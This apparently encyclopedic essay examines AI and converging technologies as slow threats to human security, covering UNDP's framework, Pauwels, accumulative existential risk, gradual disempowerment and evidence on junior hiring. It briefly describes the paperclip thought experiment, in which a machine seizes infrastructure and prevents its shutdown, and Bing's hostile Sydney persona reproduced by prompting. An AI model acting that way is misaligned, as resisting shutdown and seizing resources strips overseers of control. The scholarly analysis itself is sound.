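# Emerging technological risks as threats to long-term human security and wellbeing

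## Human security and the claim that technology can wear it down

Human security is the protection of people, rather than states, from severe and widespread threats to their lives, livelihoods and dignity. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) brought the term into wide use in 1994, after the Cold War had ended, when many conflicts were within countries rather than between them. The UNDP was mainly concerned with hunger, disease, unemployment and repression. Researchers and UN bodies have since added new technologies to the list of threats, especially artificial intelligence (AI) and its combination with biotechnology, computer networks and neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity).

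Some of the feared harms are sudden, such as an engineered outbreak or an attack on a hospital's computers. Others would build up over years with no single starting event, as people lose secure work, then the sense that anyone needs them, then their trust in institutions and each other. Eleonore Pauwels, a researcher at the United Nations University, warned of this slow damage to both security and wellbeing in *The new geopolitics of converging risks* (2019). Wellbeing means how well a person's life goes, as measured by reported life satisfaction, mental and physical health, and real opportunities.

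### From the state to the person

UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* argued that governments had long interpreted "security" too narrowly, as defending territory, pursuing national interests abroad or avoiding nuclear war. It said that most people worry about other things, such as whether their family will eat, whether their job will last and whether the police will torture them. The report defined human security as both safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden and hurtful disruptions of daily life, at home, at work or in the community. It added that people can lose this security in "a slow, silent process" or in an abrupt emergency.

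UNDP sorted the threats under seven headings:

- economic security, an assured basic income, from work or in the last resort from a public safety net;
- food security, physical and economic access to food at all times;
- health security, protection from disease and access to care;
- environmental security, a healthy physical environment;
- personal security, safety from violence, whether it comes from a state, a criminal or a relative;
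- community security, the survival of the groups and relationships people belong to;
- political security, life in a society that honours basic rights.

UNDP judged that only about a quarter of the world's people were economically secure in this sense.

UNDP made two other points in 1994 that are relevant to technology. The first was that early prevention costs far less than late intervention. Its example was HIV/AIDS, which cost roughly $240 billion during the 1980s, when a few billion spent on primary health care and family planning education could have helped to contain it. The second was that human security differs from human development. Development widens people's choices, while security means that people can use those choices safely and be fairly confident of still having them tomorrow. A woman in Kyrgyzstan described human security to UNDP's field staff as "faith in tomorrow". Damage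 to that confidence reduces human security even for someone who still has an income and a home.

Later UN texts tightened the wording. In 2003 the Commission on Human Security, which Sadako Ogata and Amartya Sen chaired, defined the aim of human security in *Human Security Now* as protecting the "vital core" of all human lives in ways that enhance freedom and fulfilment. The vital core is the set of elementary rights and freedoms that bear on survival, livelihood and dignity. The commissioners declined to list these, reasoning that people in different societies consider different things vital. In 2012 the General Assembly adopted resolution 66/290, a common understanding of human security among member states. It covers people's survival, livelihood and dignity, and their right to live free from fear and want. It also states that human security does not replace state security, and it leaves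 governments with the main responsibility for protecting their citizens.

That last provision is awkward when the government itself is the danger. Suppose a government connects street cameras with facial recognition to its records of employment, credit and travel. The police catch two foreign saboteurs and break up a plot against the cabinet, which improves national security. The cameras also place a schoolteacher near a protest. She loses her job, fails a credit check and stops seeing the friends she went with. The system that protected the ministers has reduced her political, economic and community security.

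Parts of such a system existed by 2018. In a *UN Chronicle* article (United Nations, 2018), Pauwels described government-sponsored databases of faces, genomes and financial records, meant to connect with credit ratings, jobs and rankings of citizens' loyalty. She also reported that the photographs and saliva samples of 5,000 school students had gone into one database without their informed consent.

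### The quarrel over breadth

Human security covers problems ranging from famine to the fear of losing a job, and critics have called the concept too broad. In *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* (2001), the political scientist Roland Paris objected that the usual definitions include everything from physical safety to psychological wellbeing. Such definitions don't help a minister decide how to spend a limited budget, because they make everything they cover a priority. They also make research harder. If poverty, illness, repression and mistrust all count as insecurity by definition, it is hard to study whether one causes another.

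Narrower definitions did not persuade Paris either. Gary King and Christopher Murray, for instance, proposed counting the years a person can expect to live without falling below a critical threshold in any domain of wellbeing. Paris objected that the choice of domains rested on particular values that others need not share. He preferred to use "human security" as the name of a research field that studies military and non-military threats to societies, groups and individuals, rather than as a guide to policy.

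In a 2004 article in the journal *Security Dialogue*, Taylor Owen proposed a definition of human security based on a threshold. Owen classified threats by severity rather than cause. A flood, an epidemic or a militia counts only if it endangers the vital core of many people's lives. By this test, a clerk's worry about new office software is not a human security threat, but it clearly is one when most households in a region lose their income and have no safety net.

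A threshold answers the minister better than the researcher. It shortens the list of priorities, though someone must still decide where to set it, and that decision is partly political. It does little to separate causes from effects. Slow harm is also harder to judge against a threshold. A flood can cross it in a night, but a gradual loss of confidence may never cross it in any one year, even if the total after twenty years is large. Owen's test can identify such chronic risk (continuing damage that builds up without a triggering event) only if the people applying it measure harm over a long enough period. Anyone who claims that technology erodes human security therefore has to show that it seriously damages many people's survival, livelihood or dignity, not just that it annoys or worries its users.

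### Emerging, converging and dual-use technologies

An emerging technology is one that is not yet mature or widely used but that people expect to have large effects. AI in 2026 fits this description only in part, because it is already widely used but not yet mature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) described the performance of the leading systems that May as uneven and dependent on context.

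Technological convergence is the combination of two or more technologies to do what none could do alone. "Affective computing", for example, combines a camera that records a person's face, a database of their past behaviour, and a learning algorithm that uses both to estimate their mood and choose a message to suit it. Pauwels wrote in 2018 that algorithms of this type could "analyse us, nudge us and communicate with us". The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which trains officials and diplomats, warned in its *REAIM2024 Full Summary Report* (2025) that converging technologies become hybrid systems whose effects are increasingly hard to understand or foresee.

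However, technical feasibility alone does not determine whether a combination of technologies will matter. The experts who took part in the UK government's *Securing converged technologies* regarded AI and quantum engineering as foundations for convergence, but held that geopolitics, markets and everyday habits of use shape its impact. A forecast that considers only the technology will miss much of this.

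A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, whether or not it converges with other technologies. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset, an ability that may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments. Software that infers emotion is a more everyday example. In her 2018 article, Pauwels described Facebook's work on a program to recognise suicidal thoughts in conversation and the use of emotional analysis in American courts to look for remorse in video depositions. She concluded that AI is as likely to disempower populations as to empower them, but she gave no figures to support this, so the claim is better read as a caution than as an estimate.

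### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

To say that a technology can do harm is not yet to say how large the risk is. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, uses a formula familiar from American national security work:

**Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

A threat is an actor, system or process able to cause harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in people, institutions or infrastructure that lets a threat cause harm, and the consequence is the resulting harm. Risk is the product of all three. In a hypothetical case, criminals have a 20% chance of attacking a hospital's network in a given year, an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, and 1,000 patients would miss treatment if it did. The risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000, or an average of 100 missed treatments a year. Halving any one factor halves the risk, so the hospital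 can protect its patients by repairing its software even if the police never find the criminals. The Federation gives the example of polio, where vaccination greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus.

The Federation warns against taking the formula literally, citing the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who in 2008 set out its limits when applied to terrorist attacks. The three factors are not independent. Attackers adapt, so if the hospital repairs its software, the criminals may go after its suppliers. Vulnerabilities shift in response to defences, and the consequences of one event change how people behave before the next.

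The formula fits slow social damage even less well. The Federation defines threat in terms of actors, intentions and capabilities, which suits a terrorist or a hostile state. But a firm can cause harm by automating its call centre without intending any, which is why the wider definition above includes processes. Consequences can also become vulnerabilities. Distrust of health authorities, for example, is a harm that also leaves people more exposed to the next epidemic. The formula is still useful for considering where to intervene, but it cannot quantify this kind of damage unless someone first measures how much each loss contributes to the next.

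### Pauwels's argument

The United Nations University dates Pauwels's report 3 January 2019, while the UN's library catalogue gives 29 April. The report examines the convergence of AI with affective computing, cyber and biotechnologies, robotics and additive manufacturing (3D printing). Pauwels started from the premise that the global implications are poorly understood and that international institutions have few tools to anticipate them. Much of the report concerns states and conflict. But in discussing what she called the human side of global security risks, she warned that technology could have a "long-term and corrosive impact" on people's security and wellbeing, according to the blog Think UN.

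Pauwels argues that complex technological change makes people unsure that their jobs will last, and that growing numbers come to fear belonging to a useless and irrelevant class. This fear can spread well beyond those who actually lose a job. In her account, psychological and emotional wellbeing declines. Groups that society already serves badly are disempowered in new ways because they have no part in the innovation that is changing their lives, and trust and social cohesion weaken as a result. Pauwels added that without citizen engagement and some check on the power of minority interests, technological development will go ahead unhindered, for better or quite possibly for worse. These effects could then reinforce one another, since people who have withdrawn from public life are poorly placed to provide that check.

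UNDP had already made much of this argument in 1994, before it was applied to AI. It said that people who perceive threats to their immediate security often become less tolerant, and that political conflict can follow where people see the basis of their livelihood erode, as with access to water in parts of Central Asia and the Arab states. Pauwels describes the same mechanism but makes technology the initial cause.

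She framed the sequence as foresight, describing what could or may happen, and gave no rates for the steps. Each step can fail separately. Good unemployment insurance may stop uncertainty about work from becoming a fear of irrelevance. Workers who do feel threatened sometimes organise, which would strengthen cohesion among them. If each step is only fairly likely given the one before, the whole sequence is much less likely than any single step, so evidence that AI unsettles workers does not establish that it dissolves trust.

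Pauwels also describes a second way technology could weaken human security, through information and surveillance, which does not depend on job losses. In her 2018 article for the United Nations, she argued that forged video and targeted propaganda could erode trust between citizens and the state, and among states. She said such misuse was then happening at a low level. By May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists listed realistic synthetic media among the things leading AI systems can generate. The capability now exists, but that alone does not show how it has affected trust.

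Three years after Pauwels's report, UNDP's *New threats to human security in the anthropocene* (2022) devoted a chapter to digital technology. It counts the technology's downsides as one of four threats, alongside violent conflict, inequalities between groups and the changing challenges to healthcare systems. UNDP considered the forms of these threats and the links among them new, in a period when human activity is altering the whole planet, but not the underlying threats. The report also found a sense of insecurity that measures of income or schooling would miss. People's sense of safety was at a low in almost every country, and people with some of the best health, wealth and education were more anxious than ten years earlier.

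The foreword to that report describes a strong association between declining trust and rising feelings of insecurity. This is consistent with the later steps of Pauwels's argument, but the foreword does not identify technology as the cause. UNDP also names COVID-19, climate change and biodiversity loss. The association could run in either direction, since insecurity may make people less trusting or distrust may make them feel less safe.

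### The Global South and the observatory

Pauwels argued that states in the Global South would be the first vulnerable targets, because many of them struggle to build the capacity to develop and use these technologies. Think UN reports her concern that such states could become "ungoverned cyberspaces", from which outsiders extract data and the value it creates, and that a fragile state could become a liability for its whole region. In 2018 she had used the stronger term "cyber-colonization" for a future in which powerful states use AI and biotechnology to understand, and potentially control, the populations of other countries. In terms of the formula, this is mainly a claim about vulnerability, since the same technology does more damage where regulators and safety nets are weak. She proposed that richer states cooperate with poorer ones by sharing data, talent, technology and security practices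 on terms that benefit both.

Pauwels called for a new social contract within countries, with public investment in the networks that help people absorb shocks and adapt. She also proposed a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence at the UN, where a strategic foresight team would bring public and private bodies together around a shared method. The observatory would write scenarios on which strategies could be based, identify and involve those with a stake in each combination of technologies, and develop coherent ways to use technology for prevention.

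The case for pooling expertise is fairly strong. The UK government research on convergence suggests that individuals lack the confidence and breadth of knowledge to identify new combinations on their own. The obstacles are political. Pauwels herself noted in 2018 that large companies may see little value in multilateral oversight of lucrative, proprietary technology, and that powerful states may prefer rules of their own. It is easier to show that cooperation is needed than that companies and states are willing to cooperate. IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* says that when the office of the UN Secretary-General surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, their answers placed technological risks among those that are very important and for which the world is least prepared.

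The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, which evaluates the available science on opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel's first publication is the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, and it will issue regular assessments and thematic briefs as the technology changes. Pauwels wanted her observatory to work further ahead, on scenarios for combinations of technologies whose effects nobody has yet been able to measure.

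## How small harms add up to lasting insecurity

The slow damage that Pauwels called corrosive is a chronic risk. An acute risk is the risk of a distinct event with a recognisable start, such as a cyberattack or an outbreak. Some official risk lists separate the two, but each can make the other worse. The link between them is resilience, the ability of people and institutions to absorb a shock and recover from it.

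A hypothetical town hospital loses a few experienced nurses every year, postpones replacing its backup generator and lets its emergency drills lapse. Patients notice nothing on an ordinary day. Then the power fails for six hours and patients die, though none died in a similar outage ten years earlier. Several exhausted nurses resign afterwards. The small losses made the hospital less resilient, so an ordinary shock did more harm and left it even less resilient when the next one came.

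### Erosion and repair

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 and falls by 3% each year, leaving about 54 after 20 years (100 × 0.97²⁰). Suppose also that the damage from a given shock varies inversely with resilience, so that halving resilience doubles the damage. A flood that would have cost $10 billion at the start would cost about $18 billion after 20 years. The cost of the same flood rises by only about 3% a year, which an observer could easily miss among the ordinary differences between floods.

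The society can also repair damage by training new nurses, replacing generators and passing better laws. If each year's repair equals that year's loss, resilience stays at 100 and the flood in year 20 still costs $10 billion. If repair restores only two-thirds of the loss, resilience falls by 1% a year, to about 82, and the flood costs about $12 billion. Before repair, the technology does the same damage in both cases as in the case without repair. A list of harms, however long and well documented, is therefore not enough to show that a technology erodes security. That depends on net erosion, which is damage minus repair. Researchers' disagreements about the long-run effects of AI are mostly about repair.

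The decline in this example is smooth, and people could reverse it at any time. Recovery can fail only if the ability to repair depends on resilience. Suppose instead that damage removes a fixed 3 points of resilience a year, and that people can restore 4% of whatever resilience they have, up to the full 100. The threshold is then 75, where they restore 3 points a year and hold steady. A society above the threshold recovers, while one below it falls further behind every year. If a shock leaves one such society at 80 and another at 70, then 20 years later the first has climbed to about 86 and the second has sunk to about 64.

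A society's resilience can't be reduced to a single score. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to its many separate parts, which tended to fail for unrelated reasons. For example, five emergency services might be able to stand in for one another, each with a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If they fail independently, all five fail together in one crisis out of 100,000. If they all come to rely on the same AI model, and their failures come from faults in that model, the figure could approach one in ten. This can happen even if each service chose the best product on the market and is as reliable as before.

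### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applied this kind of reasoning to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Most writing about existential risk from AI describes what she calls decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells a machine far more intelligent than any human to make paperclips. The machine takes over factories, computers and power supplies to make more of them, and prevents anyone from switching it off.

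Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions build up and weaken resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which people cannot recover. The outcome may be the same as in a decisive catastrophe, which has one source that reaches almost every system at once and meets no effective resistance. An accumulative catastrophe instead starts with many AI systems, most of them doing ordinary jobs, that each disrupt one part of the economy or politics. These disruptions spread to connected parts and amplify one another, and each round leaves society less able to correct the next.

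Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, forged media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks to attack infrastructure. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Citizens censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

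In one scenario, a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and the economic losses set off riots. Years of disinformation have left people distrustful of official instructions, so attempts to restore order fail. Governments dealing with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and collapse may become irreversible.

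The scenario shows how the harms could interact, but Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. She also assumes that new jobs never arrive in large numbers and that corporate resistance to taxation keeps a universal basic income too small to help. With those remedies ruled out, decline follows almost automatically. The final step, from continental blackouts to permanent collapse, is the least well supported. Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted recovered, so it is poor evidence that societies cannot recover.

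Whether these harms end in collapse matters less for human security. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates existential risks from catastrophic ones, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. A recoverable catastrophe would easily pass Owen's threshold test, and so would much of what Kasirzadeh describes before the collapse. Even if she is wrong about the collapse, the earlier harms could still seriously threaten people's livelihoods and rights.

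Nobody yet knows how to track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulation, but she acknowledges that researchers have not yet identified the early signs that corrective forces are about to fail. Without those signs, a believer in accumulative risk can explain any decade without a catastrophe as the period before the threshold.

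### Present AI as a risk factor

AI may also make another kind of catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that the AI systems of that time could do this without human-level intelligence. They took the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who used it for a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduces people's ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push the combatants towards nuclear or biological weapons.

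One causal path that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe involves relations between states. A government that believes its rival is ahead in AI spends more to catch up, takes fewer safety precautions and invests in autonomous weapons. Mutual suspicion makes it harder to cooperate on other problems, including pandemics and climate change, and raises the chance of armed conflict. Another path involves companies large enough to resist regulation. When the Australian government proposed in 2021 that platforms pay for the news they distribute, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe how facial recognition and predictive policing increase a state's power over its own citizens.

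Even a small rise in a yearly risk can matter over a long period. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war is 0.5% a year and that competition over AI raises it to 0.6%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such war rises from about 9.5% to about 11.3%. No one living through those years could detect the difference, because at either level of risk there would probably be no war.

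Events since 2022 support the first part of the path between states. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a US administration that regards its AI industry as critical to continued military dominance, and a Chinese state that puts vast resources into AI research, partly for military ends. It is much harder to establish whether this has made war more likely. The Australian dispute is also ambiguous, because it shows how much pressure a platform can put on a government but ended in an agreement.

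Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen said they were not trying to weigh AI's harms against its benefits. AI might also help governments detect an outbreak or verify a treaty. Their paper shows that there are plausible routes to catastrophe, which is useful for deciding what to watch, but it does not show that AI raises existential risk on balance.

### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that no triggering event is needed for people to lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen even if AI improves in small steps, no machine seeks power, and each system does what its owner asked.

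Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and with no guarantee. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need human work and cooperation to run. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence may matter more than the deliberate acts. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

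In the economy, this dependence takes the form of wages. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Producers grow and ship coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over the complex ones as well, though this prediction should be weighed against the evidence on jobs. If it did, firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. Students and employers would stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, so machines would replace people sooner.

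States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to create more inclusive institutions. They contrast such states with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and can give less attention to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would lose the officers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. It could keep holding elections while its citizens' wishes mattered less and less to its survival.

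The cultural argument is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and eventually consume much of what circulates, harmful ideas could outlast the people they harm. There was a small precedent in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a volatile and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it so easily.

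AI could also make existing problems worse. For example, a media company that already profits from compulsive viewing might use AI to learn what each viewer finds hardest to resist. The company would have the same incentives as before, but it could act on them more effectively.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we may not be able to rely on the state to restrain companies, or on public opinion to restrain the state, because influence can run in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that repairing one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. This explains why a society might fail to recover even if its members try to.

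Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food in an economy that serves other purposes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the harsher outcome from widespread use of AI to lost jobs, and then to people being unable to pay for basic needs. Because no single system or event causes the harm, much of the protection has to come later, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

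People can depend on AI without being permanently disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. People constantly delegate to doctors, pilots and elected representatives, and remain able to replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, makes a similar distinction for individuals. Deferring to a chatbot is not in itself a loss of power, but it can become one if, for example, the user ends up with a distorted picture of reality.

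### The reply that societies adapt

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but its effects will be large only after companies build products with it, people decide to use them, and workplaces, laws and habits change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

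Safety concerns slow diffusion further. Epic's program for predicting sepsis in hospitals looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, though for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That figure is now dated, and the models have improved a great deal since. Their argument does not depend on it, because they hold that the limits on diffusion would apply however fast the underlying methods advanced.

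They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as an example of repair. Share prices plunged, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. They expect workers to move to tasks that machines do not yet perform, including some that do not yet exist.

Slow diffusion of a technology gives people time to repair the damage it causes, but even a loss of 3% a year accumulates if no one repairs it. The Industrial Revolution, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a precedent, brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. Societies eventually adapted, but some workers died before they could benefit.

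Narayanan and Kapoor take chronic risk seriously. They write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the erosion of social trust become far more important than an AI takeover. They compare this shift to Kasirzadeh's distinction, with two reservations. They think she still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they are concerned about the current path of capitalism. They also consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. The two sides are therefore closer on human security than the title of their essay suggests.

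They propose building resilience in advance by protecting the press and labour markets, increasing technical expertise in government and setting up early warning systems. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that they should have been clearer about the value of resilience against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, which weakens any forecast that assumes they will.

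Critics of gradual disempowerment have focused on the claim that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, points out that people will still own capital when their labour has lost its value. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Wealthy consumers would also still shape culture through what they buy. The author finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control, provided their AI systems are truthful and do what they want. The author considers the gradual disempowerment of all humans about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

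This is a good objection to the existential claim, but it gives little reason to expect human security. The same author accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much capital, and that power could become concentrated among very few people. If a few thousand owners prospered while billions depended on their goodwill, that would not count as human disempowerment by the strictest definition, but most people would still have no economic or political security. Ownership is also less secure than it looks, because someone who lives on dividends has no other income if the state stops enforcing her property rights, whereas a worker who loses her savings can go on earning.

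*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, makes the political version of the reply, that people will keep the right to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute what it earns. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) disputes that this would be enough. It argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgment, its staff lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to exercise it, until voters retain formal authority over decisions they can no longer contest. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether societies were in good enough condition to begin with, since people who already struggle to agree on facts may not recognise that anything needs correcting. These two objections describe what could happen and have little measurement behind them, but they are about the right question, because the right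 to vote protects people only while they can understand and reverse what officials and machines have done.

Jedlička objects to the method used by both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised, resisted and changed course. They also respond to what they expect, as when depositors cause a bank to fail by withdrawing their money because they fear it will. He therefore predicts reversals and sudden breaks, some set off by the mere anticipation of powerful AI.

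He slightly overstates the case. Kasirzadeh's own diagram of accumulative risk shows partial recoveries along a worsening trend, and Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. But neither paper gives organised resistance much weight, and a forecast that leaves it out will probably show too steady a decline. Resistance can also cause harm. Jedlička expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI, so a society might escape slow disempowerment through strikes, repression or violence, which themselves threaten human security.

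### Observations that would separate the two views

To help settle the dispute, it would be useful to observe what happens after something goes wrong and who benefits the rest of the time. Wider use of AI would not settle it, because both sides expect AI use to spread. Economic growth would not settle it either, because Kulveit and colleagues predict that prosperity could hide a loss of influence.

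| What to observe | If damage outpaces repair | If societies adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending as AI produces more of GDP | Its share of the economy falls and stays down | New work, ownership or taxes sustain it |
| Recovery from shocks of similar size | It takes longer each time | It takes as long as before, or less |
| AI systems that cause harm | They stay in use because nobody can manage without them | Owners or regulators restrict or replace them |
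| States that tax wages less and AI profits more | They neglect schools and suppress protest | They go on answering to voters |
| Essential services that use AI | They fail together | They fail separately and cover for one another |

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that would help fill in such a table, such as AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still create. These measures show how far people have handed tasks over. They need to be paired with measures of whether people can take the tasks back, because extensive delegation is compatible with either view.

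Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's main effects to unfold over decades, so five years of calm or of layoffs would not settle their disagreement with Kasirzadeh. Annual hospital drills could provide some evidence much sooner. A hospital can have staff work for a day without their AI systems and count how many patients they treat. If the number keeps falling and the hospital has no other fallback, its resilience is declining, even if its everyday performance has never been better.

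## Work, income and the sense of being needed

People who lose work to automation lose a wage, and they may also lose a daily routine, the company of colleagues and the sense that somebody needs them. Money may not make up for these other losses, which are the subject of Pauwels's warning about people who come to fear that they are irrelevant.

### How automation reaches households

A job consists of many tasks, and software usually takes over some before it can take over all. Suppose an insurance office employs 100 junior clerks, and 20 of them leave or are promoted each year. Once AI drafts the routine letters, the office hires 15 juniors a year instead of 20. Four years later it has 80 juniors and has dismissed nobody. This hurts the applicants it didn't hire, who don't appear in any count of layoffs. It also hurts the clerks who stay, because with fewer openings elsewhere they can't so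 easily threaten to leave, and their employer has less reason to raise their pay.

The same software could increase hiring if cheaper letters brought in enough new customers, but those gains may come late. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation, using records of 84 US industries from 1978 to 1998 that separate existing employers from later entrants. Existing firms can stop hiring within weeks, while new firms have to open before they can hire. A few weak years for new workers would therefore be consistent with either a lasting loss of jobs or a slow recovery.

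*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more for entry-level staff than for experienced staff. Among large firms in the information economy, 43% expected to take on fewer juniors. In an experiment within the survey, managers read about extra work of the kind juniors usually do. Some were told the tasks were routine, and others that they needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, so the type of work matters as well as the worker's seniority.

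These are forecasts, and they count firms rather than jobs, so a few firms that hire heavily could outweigh many that cut slightly. Some of the expected cuts may also reflect weak business rather than AI. About 42% of firms with falling revenue expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 29% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling.

### The gap among young workers

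The best-known evidence that this has already begun comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Relative to the rest, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19%.

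The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by about 2%, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, as in the insurance office. Dismissals did not rise. The gap was widest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

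Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted the number of jobs rather than basic pay. In 2025, however, Azar and colleagues found lower pay at exposed firms, including a 6.3% drop in starting wages for junior positions. The effect on bargaining power is therefore less clear than the effect on hiring.

The fall in junior hiring may be due to remote work rather than AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When they tested the two together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often until they could not distinguish it from zero. They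 suggest that juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when working remotely, which makes them a worse investment for firms.

AI and remote work are hard to separate as causes because they affect many of the same people. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The timing gives some support to the remote-work explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026).

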